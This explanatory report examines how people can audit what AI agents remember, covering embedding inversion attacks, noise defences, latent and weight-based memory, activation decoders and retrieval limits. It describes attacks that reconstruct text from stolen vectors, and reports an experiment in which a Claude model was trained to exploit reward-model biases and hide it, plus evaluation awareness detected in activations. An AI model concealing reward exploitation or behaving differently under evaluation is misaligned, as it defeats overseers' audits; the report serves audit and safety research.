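Elaasar and Lopes didn't test longer texts. The earlier results suggest that exact recovery would be rare for a full page, since the same few hundred or thousand numbers have to represent much more information. This is only partly reassuring for agent memory, because agents often save single sentences and vector stores split long documents into chunks. The study also didn't measure how often names and numbers were recovered correctly. An attacker may still learn that Dana approves releases if the reconstruction gets another word wrong, so the exact-match rate could understate the risk. On the other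 hand, the study didn't test the attack model without the stolen vector, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the vector and how much from the model's skill at predicting common phrases.

Newer attacks need less preparation. For text-embedding-3-small, Elaasar and Lopes had to train their attack models for about two and a half days on five graphics processors. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, a method that needs no special training and no leaked examples. An existing language model proposes sentences, and the software keeps those whose embeddings come closest to the target. The attacker still needs access to the embedding model.

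### What this means for privacy and for audits

A company should protect its vectors as carefully as the text they came from, because someone who steals thousands of them can do a lot of damage even if only a quarter of the texts can be reconstructed exactly. In security notes quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer's blog post, Cursor describes an attack on its database as "somewhat difficult" but acknowledges that an intruder could learn things about users' code.

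An auditor needs more than that. If the release agent's text were lost and only its vectors remained, an attack that worked as well as it did on the general instructions would recover about 245 of every 1,000 notes exactly. The software could identify many of these, because Morris and colleagues treat a similarity of exactly 1 as proof of a match. The other 755 or so would each contain at least one error, which could be worse than no information if, for example, an approval rule named the wrong person. The Nabo Gass example shows that even a guess with a similarity of 0.99 can have the wrong date and town.

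Inversion works better for checking a suspicion. An auditor who thinks a vector-only store contains "Dana must approve releases" can embed that sentence and compare it with every stored vector. A similarity of 1 would confirm that the note is there. But the auditor has to guess the exact wording, and this check can't find notes that nobody thought to look for.

### Hiding text by adding noise

One defence is to add a small random amount to every number in a vector before storing it:

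`stored vector = embedding + λ × random noise`

The value of λ (lambda) sets how much noise there is. Search needs only an approximate position, since the right note usually stays closer to the question than the others do. Inversion depends on finer detail, so a little noise harms it more. Morris and colleagues measured search quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and reconstruction on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards matching sequences of words:

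| Noise (λ) | Search quality | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

A noise setting of 0.01 looks almost ideal, while ten times as much makes the store useless. However, the attack model was trained on clean vectors, and one trained on noisy vectors might do better. Feng and colleagues also found that much of the wording survives at 0.01. Across ten collections, word overlap between the reconstructions and the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell to about 0.4, from between 0.69 and 0.98 without noise. The reconstructed sentences were scrambled, but one that contains "Dana", "approve" and "releases" still reveals what the note said.

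Adding more noise to embeddings makes sensitive words harder to recover, but it also makes the embeddings less useful. In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) added enough noise to cut the recovery of sensitive words from 60% to 22% on one set of sentences. The embeddings' score on a standard test of sentence similarity fell from 74 to 61. When the researchers concentrated the noise on the numbers most closely linked to the sensitive words, recovery fell to 19% and the score fell only to 65.

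Seputis and colleagues tried a simpler approach: rounding each number to fit in 8 bits. On one collection, this cut the reconstruction score from 59 to 19 with no loss of search quality. On a collection of short questions, which are closer in length to an agent's notes, the score fell only from 36 to 27.

None of these defences helps if an intruder can read the text stored beside the vector. For a typical agent memory store, the company has to restrict access to the whole entry.

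## Can people read memory held in a model's internal states or weights?

Nobody can read latent or parametric memory by opening the file, because it contains numbers whose meanings no one assigned. A second model can translate some kinds of latent memory back into text. This works well when developers train the memory system to be reversible, although the text may contain a wrong name or other detail. Changed weights are harder to read, and people mostly have to question the model and infer from its answers what it has retained.

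### How latent memory works

A language model processes text by turning each token into a list of numbers, called an input embedding, and passing these lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. The intermediate results are called activations. Latent memory saves some of these activations or something derived from them.

The simplest version saves the attention cache. Attention is the step in each layer that lets the model use earlier tokens when it processes a later one. For every token, the layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. It compares the later token's own list, called a query, with the earlier keys, and gives the values with the best-matching keys a larger share of the result:

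`attention output = share₁ × value₁ + share₂ × value₂ + ...`

Software normally caches the keys and values so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new word. A memory system can also save the cache to disk and load it in a later session, and the model then continues as if it had just read the text. Only the model that produced the cache can use it. The files are large. In a model with 32 layers, where each key and each value has 1,024 numbers, a six-token note takes up 6 × 32 × 2 × 1,024 numbers, or about 393,000.

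Each key and value belongs to a particular token, so software that also keeps the text can label them. But the labels don't fully describe the contents, because after the first layer, the numbers for "approve" also reflect the words before it. If someone replaced the cached numbers for "Dana" with those for "Omar", the numbers for "must approve releases" would still partly reflect "Dana".

Other systems compress the text first. An encoder, usually a language model with extra training, reads a passage and produces a small set of memory vectors. The software then inserts these vectors among the input embeddings, where the words of the passage would otherwise go:

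```
With text:            [the words of the passage] [Publish] [version] [2.4]
With latent memory:   [v1] [v2] ... [v15]        [Publish] [version] [2.4]
```

An ordinary input embedding represents one entry in the model's vocabulary, so software can look up which word it stands for. A memory vector matches no entry and may combine information from a dozen words, so a person needs a decoder to find out which ones.

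### NextMem, a latent memory with a decoder

In NextMem, the reversible system that Zhang and colleagues built, the encoder and decoder are both versions of Qwen3-8B, an open language model. Each has its own small set of added weights. The system stores and recovers a passage like this:

1. The software puts a special marker at the end of the passage and runs the encoder. The last layer's output at the marker becomes the first memory vector.
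2. The software adds that vector to the end of the input and runs the encoder again. The output at the new last position becomes the second vector. This continues until there are 15.
3. The system saves the 15 vectors.
4. To recover the text, the software gives the decoder the vectors followed by the marker, and the decoder writes the passage one token at a time.

In the first stage of training, the decoder learned to copy from examples that contained a text, the marker and the same text again. In the second stage, the researchers replaced the first 16 tokens of each text with one memory vector and trained the encoder until the decoder could restore the missing words. They then replaced 32 tokens with two vectors, and so on, up to 240 tokens with 15 vectors. On one dataset, the overlap between the recovered and original words was 0.855 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.016 without the second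 stage.

Zhang and colleagues compared NextMem with three other systems. ICAE compresses text into 128 vectors, DeepSeek-OCR turns text into an image and then into 16 vectors, and DyPRAG stores a passage as a change to a model's weights. The table gives the word overlap for each.

| Type of text | NextMem | ICAE | DeepSeek-OCR | DyPRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences (HotpotQA) | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
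| Simulated conversations (LoCoMo) | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Chats with an assistant (LongMemEval) | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs (SQuAD) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| English exam passages (RACE) | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.07 |

Of the five collections, the conversations and chats are the closest to an agent's memory. They are also the fairer test, because the researchers used them mainly for evaluation but split the other three into training and test portions.

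Even with an overlap of 0.96, an auditor needs to know which words are wrong. The researchers give an example about a woman called Alice. When the passage was 91 words long, the decoder dropped the word "recently", capitalised "master's" and got everything else right. At 190 words, close to the system's limit, it changed Alice's location from Los Angeles to San Francisco, her violin to a bass, her Tesla Model 3 to a Model S, and her white cat to a white bunny. At 263 words, it also gave her a Mercedes.

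Zhang and colleagues call the changes at 190 words "minor associative substitutions", which is fair if the aim is to preserve the gist, but the changes matter more in an audit. The new words fit their sentences as well as the old ones did, so a reader would have no reason to suspect an error if, for example, "Dana must approve releases" came back as "Diana must approve releases". An auditor could partly guard against this by encoding the recovered text again and comparing the result with the stored vectors. NextMem also did slightly worse on very short texts, possibly because the decoder invented material. This matters because agents write a lot of short notes.

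### Using, searching and editing the vectors

An agent can put these memory vectors straight into the model or decode them into text first. NextMem did much better with decoding. On questions about the assistant chats, it answered 20% correctly from the vectors and 54% from the decoded text, compared with 70% when the model had the original text. On the HotpotQA questions, the figures were 52%, 81% and 94%.

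Decoding the vectors into text before the model uses them also makes the agent easier to audit. The software can log the text, so a person can read exactly what the model received, including any mistakes. If the model uses the vectors directly, the decoded text is produced only for the auditor and may not match how the model interprets them. For example, the decoder might produce "Dana" when the model doesn't treat the vectors as meaning "Dana".

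ICAE had the opposite strengths. The model scored 86% on the HotpotQA questions when it used ICAE's vectors directly, but the text recovered from them was less accurate. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between reconstructing text accurately and producing vectors that a model can readily use.

Searching the vectors worked less well than searching ordinary embeddings. The researchers averaged each memory's vectors into one and ranked the memories by cosine similarity. For the simulated conversations, a relevant passage was among the first five results for 44% of questions, compared with 80% using BGE-M3, a model built for search. A person looking for notes about Dana would probably do better to decode every memory and search the text, as long as the decoder spelled her name correctly.

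Some evidence suggests that different vectors hold different parts of a passage. The researchers took a paragraph of eight sentences, changed the names and other details one sentence at a time, and measured how far each vector moved. Changes near the start mostly affected the early vectors, and changes near the end mostly affected the later ones. The researchers suggest that this could help with editing. However, a vector that moves when one sentence changes may also hold information from other sentences, so editing it could change those too. An earlier attempt to translate each vector into a single word produced scattered words from the passage that didn't summarise it.

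Rounding each number in the vectors to one of 16 levels saves storage, and it lowered the word overlap on the assistant chats only from 0.944 to 0.936. The text also stayed readable after the researchers added moderate random noise to the vectors. These results weaken the idea that latent memory is private because people can't read it. Zhang and colleagues have published NextMem's code and trained models, so someone who steals vectors from an unmodified copy can download the decoder to read them.

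### How parametric memory works

Parametric memory adds a stored change to the model's weights, often in a form called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights are arranged in large tables, and LoRA represents the change to a table as the product of two much smaller ones. In the smallest possible case, a column of two numbers and a row of two numbers produce a change to four weights:

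```
(2)                     (0.2   0.6)
(1)  ×  (0.1  0.3)  =   (0.1   0.3)
```

A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has almost 17 million weights. A LoRA module can change all of them with about 131,000 numbers, held in two smaller tables, one with 16 columns and the other with 16 rows. NextMem's encoder and decoder each use modules of this size to learn how to encode or decode, not to store the memories themselves.

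A developer could store the Dana note this way by training a module on questions such as "Who approves releases?" until the model answers "Dana". Training adjusts the numbers in both small tables together. No single number stands for Dana or for approval, and the same numbers may affect the answers to unrelated questions.

In DyPRAG, a separate network reads a passage and directly produces a LoRA module for it, without training on each note. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover the passages from these modules and got almost nothing back (see the table above). With the modules attached, the model still answered 50% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, but only 2% of the questions about simulated conversations. HotpotQA is based on Wikipedia, so the underlying model may have been able to answer many of its questions without the modules. DyPRAG is one small system built to help answer questions,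 and a larger module trained so that its text can be recovered might do better. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that an auditor could read a note back from a LoRA module.

Some systems keep changing the weights while the agent is in use. After each new piece of text, the software calculates how to alter the weights so that the model predicts that text better, then applies a small change. Each update starts from weights that the previous updates have already altered:

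`new change = update(new text, original weights + old change)`

After a hundred sessions, the memory is still a single set of numbers. If the model learns of Omar's appointment in session 80, the update may make it answer "Omar" without erasing everything it learned about Dana. Saving a copy of the numbers after each session would show when they changed, but not what the session's text said.

Separate memory modules, such as one for each project, avoid some of this. A module may be a small network or a bank of trained vectors that the model uses. A company can record when it made each module and from which texts. It can also ask the model "Who approves releases?" with and without a module attached. If the model answers "Dana" with the module and "I don't know" without it, the module supplied the name. But this only tests the questions someone thinks to ask, and that question may not reveal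 that the model would also say Dana decides what ships.

### Making part of the weights easier to inspect

In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues at Apple (2026) changed the design of the model itself. Their work concerns the feed-forward modules, the parts of each layer that process tokens individually after attention has combined information between them. These modules hold about two-thirds of a language model's weights.

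Researchers often describe a feed-forward module as a memory made of many cells, each with a key and a value of its own. These are fixed weights, unlike the keys and values in the attention cache. The module compares its input with every key and adds up the values, counting the best matches most heavily:

`output = strength₁ × value₁ + strength₂ × value₂ + ...`

In an ordinary model, it is hard to tell what a cell responds to because the input already mixes the current token with its context. The number of possible inputs is practically unlimited. MemoryLLM gives each feed-forward module only the token's original embedding. Attention runs in parallel and handles the context:

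`next layer's input = current input + attention(current input) + feed-forward(token embedding)`

The feed-forward output for a given token is now always the same, so software can compute it once for each token in the vocabulary and store the results in a table. A researcher can then check which cells each of the roughly 128,000 tokens uses. When Jaiswal and colleagues grouped tokens by the cells they used, the groups made sense to people. Some contained personal names, others places or punctuation marks. The researchers suggest that people could edit knowledge or suppress toxic language by altering particular cells.

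An inspector can learn much less from the table about a specific belief. If "Dana" is a single token, it has the same entry in "Dana must approve releases" as in "Dana wrote the test suite". The sentences differ in how their words combine, which still depends on attention, and attention is as opaque as usual. The cells' values are also still lists of numbers. An inspector could learn that "Dana" uses many of the same cells as other first names, but would not find an entry for the approval rule.

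MemoryLLM's feed-forward memory also comes from training on large amounts of text, not from an agent's later experience. Jaiswal and colleagues trained versions with up to a billion weights, which is small by current standards. To get closer to the performance of ordinary models, they introduced Flex-MemoryLLM, in which some of the feed-forward weights receive context again. Those weights no longer have the fixed table that makes the rest easy to inspect.

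### Describing activations in words

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders try to put a model's activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to describe an activation, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description:

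1. The software records an activation while the original model reads a text.
2. The describing model receives the activation in place of one token's embedding, and writes several short paragraphs about it.
3. The rebuilding model sees only those paragraphs and produces a new activation.
4. The software measures the squared distance between the two activations. Training rewards the describing model when the distance is small, and adjusts the rebuilding model to make it smaller.

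NextMem converts text to numbers and back, so a person can compare the result with the original text. A natural language autoencoder starts with numbers, converts them to text, and then reconstructs the numbers from that text. Comparing the original and reconstructed numbers shows how closely they match, but even a close match doesn't establish that every sentence in the text is true.

The researchers score the rebuilt activations by how much of the variation among the originals they capture. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. Before the main training, they taught the describing model to imitate summaries written by Claude, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. The imitation step also helped keep the descriptions readable. Without it, some early runs produced garbled text even as the score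 rose, presumably because training had produced a code that only the two models could use. In the final versions, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used facts they already knew about the text, such as the user's occupation, to test whether the descriptions were informative. Training improved performance on three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of that model occasionally answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, so the researchers looked for and found training examples that paired translated English prompts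 with untranslated foreign answers.

Another test checked whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions indicated this on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share. The measured rate also rose and fell as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues strengthened or weakened the model's internal signal for being tested. Nobody can observe the true rate, so they recommend using the measure to compare situations, not as an exact figure.

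Researchers can also edit the descriptions to change a model's output. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house", but this worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd, so a company would want a more dependable way to change Dana to Omar. Replacing the activation outright with the rebuilt one had no effect on this model.

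### Invented details and cost

The describing model's output often included false statements, and these didn't become rarer with training. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. Another, of a passage about Korean history, named a historical record that the passage didn't mention.

However, they were usually related to the real subject. General statements about the theme were right more often than names, quotations and other specifics. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and check them by other means. This is a sensible way to study a model's behaviour, but it is less suited to auditing memory, which often depends on specifics. For example, an auditor may need to know whether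 the agent will contact Dana or Omar to approve a release, not just that someone must approve it.

The researchers also tried using the rebuilding model to check whether the claims in a description were true. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results varied too much to show whether any single claim was true.

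The describing model is also a capable language model, so it may infer something that the activation doesn't contain and report it along with the rest. Researchers can easily catch errors about the text because they have the text, but they could miss an error about what the model being studied had internally represented.

The computation required limits how much anyone can read. The describing model writes about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training a describing model for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a smaller effort for an open Qwen model, which captured 70% of the variation after training on only 20,000 documents.

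Activation oracles, another type of decoder, answer specific questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. This helps an auditor who already suspects something, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their versions' scores by up to 10%. The oracle could also build a plausible answer from the question itself, for example if the auditor asks, "Does this memory say that Dana approves releases?"

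The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts an activation represents, using a fixed calculation at each layer and no second language model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that an improved version, the J++ lens, more reliably identified the intermediate ideas in a model's reasoning. They describe this work as preliminary. A list of concepts such as "Dana", "approval" and "release" would be a useful clue, but it wouldn't show whether Dana gives approval or asks for it.

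### From activations to an agent's memory

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built and tested their method on activations captured while a model was processing text, not on memory an agent had stored, which can be quite different. Their main decoders read activations from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. NextMem's vectors come from the last layer of a specially trained encoder, an attention cache holds keys and values from every layer, and a LoRA module consists of weights, not activations. A decoder trained on one of these can't be expected to read another without more training.

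An auditor could instead apply the decoder while the agent is using its memory. Suppose the release agent has the Dana note in its weights and someone asks it to publish version 2.4. The auditor reads descriptions of the activations just before the agent chooses whom to contact. Several descriptions might mention a manager's approval, or even Dana. This could reveal what the memory contributes to that decision, but not what else the memory contains.

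One of Anthropic's experiments comes fairly close to reading memory from a model's internals. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed supposed biases in the software that scores AI models' answers during training. They then trained the model to exploit those biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to find the reason for the odd behaviour. According to Anthropic, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders, even without access to the training documents, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Some of the autoencoders' descriptions named the Oxford study.

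So people can sometimes recover knowledge that training has put into a model's weights, but the auditor still failed in more than five out of six attempts. The choice of layer also mattered, since decoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. The describing model began as a copy of the altered model, so it had the invented study in its own weights, and some of what it wrote may have come from there rather than from the activation.

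*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability researchers have moved towards work that can help with safety soon. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. Anthropic has already used natural language autoencoders in pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but it tries to confirm their output by independent methods before fully trusting it. The same approach would suit memory audits, where a person could treat a decoder's output as a lead to check against other evidence.

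The original text is the best evidence to check against. In the experiment with the invented study, auditors who could search the collection containing the documents often typed in "reward model", the name for the scoring software, and found the study almost immediately. Natural language autoencoders gave these auditors no added advantage. The source text shows what the model was trained on, though not how much of it the model retained. A company that trains the Dana note into a LoRA module can save the note and the date with the module, so Omar can search for "Dana" before anyone tries to decode the weights.

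## How can a person find everything an agent remembers about one subject?

The only dependable way to find everything an agent remembers about a subject is to read every entry, or have a model read them. An agent's own search tool returns only a few of the best matches, which is usually enough for the agent's work but not for someone who has to correct every note on the subject. Reading everything is often practical for text memory and for vector stores that keep their text. With latent or parametric memory, an auditor has to question the model or use a decoder, and neither method can show that a belief is absent.

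### What an agent needs and what an auditor needs

Two measures describe how well a search has done:

`precision = relevant notes returned / all notes returned`

`recall = relevant notes returned / all relevant notes in the store`

Suppose the release agent has 5,000 notes, and 12 of them assume that Dana approves releases.

| Search result | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 notes, all relevant | 100% | 83% |
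| 10 notes, 7 relevant | 70% | 58% |
| 100 notes, 11 relevant | 11% | 92% |
| All 5,000 notes | 0.24% | 100% |

A search that returns 10 notes misses at least 2 of the 12. The agent rarely needs all 12, and a long list can do harm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a memory system with perfect recall can still fail if it overwhelms the context window. For an auditor, completeness matters more than a short list, because missing one relevant note may leave the old belief in place, while reading 89 irrelevant notes only takes an hour or two.

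Developers mostly build memory search for the agent to use. Stanford CS145's course notes, *Giving AI Agents a Long Memory*, include one sample query that matches words and another that compares embeddings, and each returns at most ten results. Without that limit, the word query would return every note that contains the word. The embedding query would return the whole store in order of similarity, because every note has some similarity to the question, and nothing in the list would mark where the relevant notes end.

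### Four ways to search

Suppose Omar wants to find every note that treats Dana as the approver. The store includes these three:

- "Dana must approve releases"
- "Dana decides what ships"
- "Check with her before publishing"

**Exact word search.** The standard tool is grep, a program that prints every line containing a given string of characters. A search for "approval" finds none of the three notes. The first contains "approve", so a search for "approv" finds it. A search for "Dana" finds the first two, but also the harmless "Dana wrote the test suite". No obvious search term finds the third. But grep doesn't miss exact matches, so if "Dana" appears in 40 lines, it prints all 40.

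**Ranked keyword search** usually uses BM25, which gives a note a higher score when it contains more of the search words and gives rare words more weight. Roughly, a word's weight is the logarithm of the total number of notes divided by the number that contain the word. If "releases" is in 500 of the 5,000 notes and "Dana" is in 50, the weights are about 2.3 and 4.6, so "Dana" counts twice as much. Many versions also reduce words to a stem, so "approval" matches "approve". A search for "release approval" would then find the first note, but still not the other two.

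**Embedding search** ranks notes by similarity of meaning, so it can find "Dana decides what ships" even if the query shares no words with it. But the note might rank 4th or 40th, so the auditor doesn't know where to stop reading. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) also found that off-the-shelf search models have blind spots for particular entities, so a search that works for Omar may work badly for Dana.

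In a **full read**, a model receives every note and a description of what to look for. It can recognise that "decides what ships" implies authority over releases, and it may work out who "her" is if the note came with its date and session. It can also overlook relevant notes. *Recall What Is Missing* (2026) includes a prompt for answering questions from memory, with a warning that the most common mistake is to find relevant items and then drop them through "overly strict filtering", and an instruction to check for items late in the list. These suggest what goes wrong in practice, but not how often.

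### Why embedding search can't return every combination

Embedding search has a mathematical limit as well as practical ones. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, so that each note is a point on a circle, and four notes are at north, east, south and west. A query is a direction, and the search returns the two notes nearest to it. A query pointing north-east returns the north and east notes, but no query returns the north and south notes together, even if they are the only two that mention Dana.

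Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general version. They scaled all vectors to a length of 1 and supposed that, for every possible set of *k* notes, some query scores those notes above all the others by a gap of at least 2γ (gamma). The argument has four steps:

1. Take two different sets of *k* notes. Each contains a note that the other lacks, so their queries must rank those two notes in opposite orders.
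2. Since each query needs a gap of 2γ, the two query vectors must be at least 2γ apart.
3. Draw a ball of radius γ around every query vector. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
4. In *d* dimensions, where *d* is how many numbers each vector has, a ball's volume grows with its radius to the power *d*. The large ball therefore has room for only so many small ones:

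`number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d`

There are about 5 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 12 notes from 5,000. With a gap of 0.2, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, the formula gives a minimum of 35 dimensions. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small has 1,536, so this limit doesn't explain why a search would miss one of Omar's 12 notes. The limit matters more for large sets, since the minimum for 1,000 notes out of a million is 3,296 dimensions, more than that model has.

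Later work has narrowed what the limit means. In *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) proved that 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough for cosine similarity, whatever the size of the store, if the gap in scores between matching entries and the rest can be arbitrarily small. For sets of 12, that is 25 dimensions. Weller and colleagues reply that such small gaps generally need infinitely precise numbers. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) studied embeddings with the widest possible gap and found that the dimensions needed grow only with the logarithm of the store's size.

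Adding dimensions can widen the gap only up to a limit. According to the conference version of Wang and colleagues' paper, the largest gap that any large store can guarantee for every set of *k* notes is about 1/√*k*, however many dimensions it uses. That is 0.29 for 12 notes and 0.1 for 100. When gaps are small, rounding or a slight change of wording can push a relevant note below an irrelevant one.

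### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT to measure how well real embedding models handle many combinations. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing nearly 50 things the person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes Quokkas?" Each question has exactly two people as its correct answer. These people all come from the same group of 46, and the questions cover almost every possible pair of them.

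The table gives the average share of the right people that each method found:

| Method | In the top 2 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Promptriever, the best embedding model at 100 results | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| Google's Gemini embedding model | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, a multi-vector model | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| BM25 | 85.7% | 93.6% |

A multi-vector model stores a separate vector for each token and matches each word of the question with the closest word in the text. This lets it pick out one item in a long list, while an ordinary embedding blends the whole list into one vector.

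BM25 did well because the questions and profiles used the same words. On a smaller version with only the 46 people, Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, below the scores of most of the embedding models. This supports searching for "Dana" by keyword, but it shows why Omar shouldn't rely on the word "approval".

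Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly when it was given all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions at once. The best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the right people in its top two results. But 46 profiles is a very small store, so this doesn't show that a model could read 5,000 notes in one pass without missing any.

Researchers disagree about why embedding models fail on LIMIT. In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note that five dimensions are enough in theory to represent its pairs, and attribute the failures to the unusual task. When they trained an ordinary embedding model on similar questions, the share of right answers that appeared in its top ten results rose from about 1% to 40%, but the model did over 40% worse on a standard web-search test. Training raised a multi-vector model's share from 40% to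 98% and lowered its web-search score by only about 1%. Weller and colleagues reached at most 2.8% by training an ordinary model, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the model and the training examples.

For *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) left the stored vectors of 20 text collections unchanged and calculated the best possible query vector for each question. On nearly every collection, these ideal queries would have found at least 95% of the relevant documents. The vectors that embedding models produced for the same questions rarely found more than half. So the stored vectors usually contain enough information, but the model turns the question into the wrong vector. An auditor can't calculate the ideal query, because that requires knowing which notes are relevant. But trying many wordings should help, as should searching with the text of a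 relevant note already found.

Ordinary embeddings may remain unable to handle some tasks. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) constructed collections for which a single vector per document would have to be exponentially large, while a multi-vector model needs only a moderate number of vectors. Searches also get worse as a store fills up with unrelated material, which will happen to an agent that takes notes for years. When Archish S and colleagues added a million web passages to a collection of scientific texts, recall in the top ten fell by roughly 20%.

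### How much do agents' memory systems miss?

Several 2026 studies measured whether memory systems return all the notes needed to answer a question. *EvoMemState* (2026) used questions whose answers depend on several memories linked by an update, a conflict or a constraint, much like the notes about Dana and Omar. MemoryBank failed to return everything relevant in 58.9% of cases, LightMem in 61.8% and Supermemory in 58.0%.

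One reason is that a ranking scores each note separately. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) describes searches that return several memories on the right topic but miss the one remaining fact needed for the answer, which falls just below the cut-off. A search might return five notes about Dana's role and leave out the one about Omar's appointment.

A search is more likely to find everything relevant if it considers more candidates. *Agent Memory as Recommendation* (2026) tested a system that collects a pool of messages from past conversations and then selects a few for the agent. Enlarging the pool from 64 messages to 128 raised the share of questions for which the system found all the necessary evidence from 82.3% to 86.1%. For one question, the five necessary messages originally ranked between 1st and 67th. A ranking model trained to keep related evidence together moved them all into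 the top seven.

These studies tested a narrower task than an audit, because the evidence for one answer is usually only part of what a store holds on a subject. A system that often misses some of that evidence is unlikely to find everything about Dana.

Information can also be lost before anyone searches. In *Beyond Memory Construction*, Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave Mem0 longer and more tangled conversations and found that it saved fewer memories, and that much of the relevant evidence was missing or incomplete. An auditor who wants to know what the agent remembers misses nothing here, because the lost information isn't in the agent's memory. But if the system kept "Dana decides what ships" and discarded the conversation behind it, the auditor can't check where the claim came from.

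The Threader system keeps the original conversations. It combines the top results from an embedding search and a BM25 keyword search, then narrows them down for the agent. An auditor can combine the same two searches without narrowing the results.

### Asking the agent what it remembers

Omar could ask the agent, "What do you remember about Dana?" If the agent uses a vector store, it answers from what its search returns, so its answer can't include memories the search missed. It may also have instructions that discourage it from admitting a gap. *Recall What Is Missing* uses a prompt that forbids the model from saying "not mentioned" or "no record". That makes sense in a test where every question has an answer, but it would be a bad instruction for an audit.

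An agent's good behaviour doesn't reliably show what is in its memory either. In tests reported in *MemAudit* (2026), agents could finish a task and satisfy a simulated user without leaving a recoverable record of what they had learned about that user.

Parametric memory contains no list of beliefs for an auditor to go through. Latent memory is a little better if the system saves a separate set of vectors for each passage, because an auditor can then decode every set, though the decoder can make mistakes.

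A model can also learn something that a particular question doesn't bring out. It might answer "I don't know" to "Who approves releases?" but still message Dana when asked to publish version 2.4. In Anthropic's experiment with the invented Oxford study, an auditor without the training documents succeeded at most 15% of the time.

A rough calculation shows how little a failure at that rate would tell Omar. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that the belief about Dana is in the weights, and his method finds such beliefs 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to 46%:

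`(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5) = 0.46`

Five failed attempts would bring it down to 31% only if they were independent, and five versions of the same question would probably miss the same memories.

### Making a complete search possible

The most useful feature is a command that lists every entry. Stanford CS145's sample table has columns for an ID, the session, the project, the date, the kind of note, the text and the embedding. Omar could list all the release agent's notes with a short query:

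```
SELECT id, session_id, created_at, content
FROM observations
WHERE project = 'release-agent'
ORDER BY id;
```

At about 20 tokens each, 5,000 short notes come to 100,000 tokens, a tenth of Claude Fable 5.2's context window. Omar would still be safer giving a model 100 notes at a time and asking it to write yes or no beside each ID for whether the note is about Dana. If the model returns 99 answers, he can see which note it skipped. He can also add invented notes about Dana, worded in different ways, to a copy of the store and count how many the model finds.

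Spot checks are a poor way to find missing notes. If Omar has found 11 of the 12 notes and reads 300 of the agent's other notes at random, he has only a 6% chance of finding the last one.

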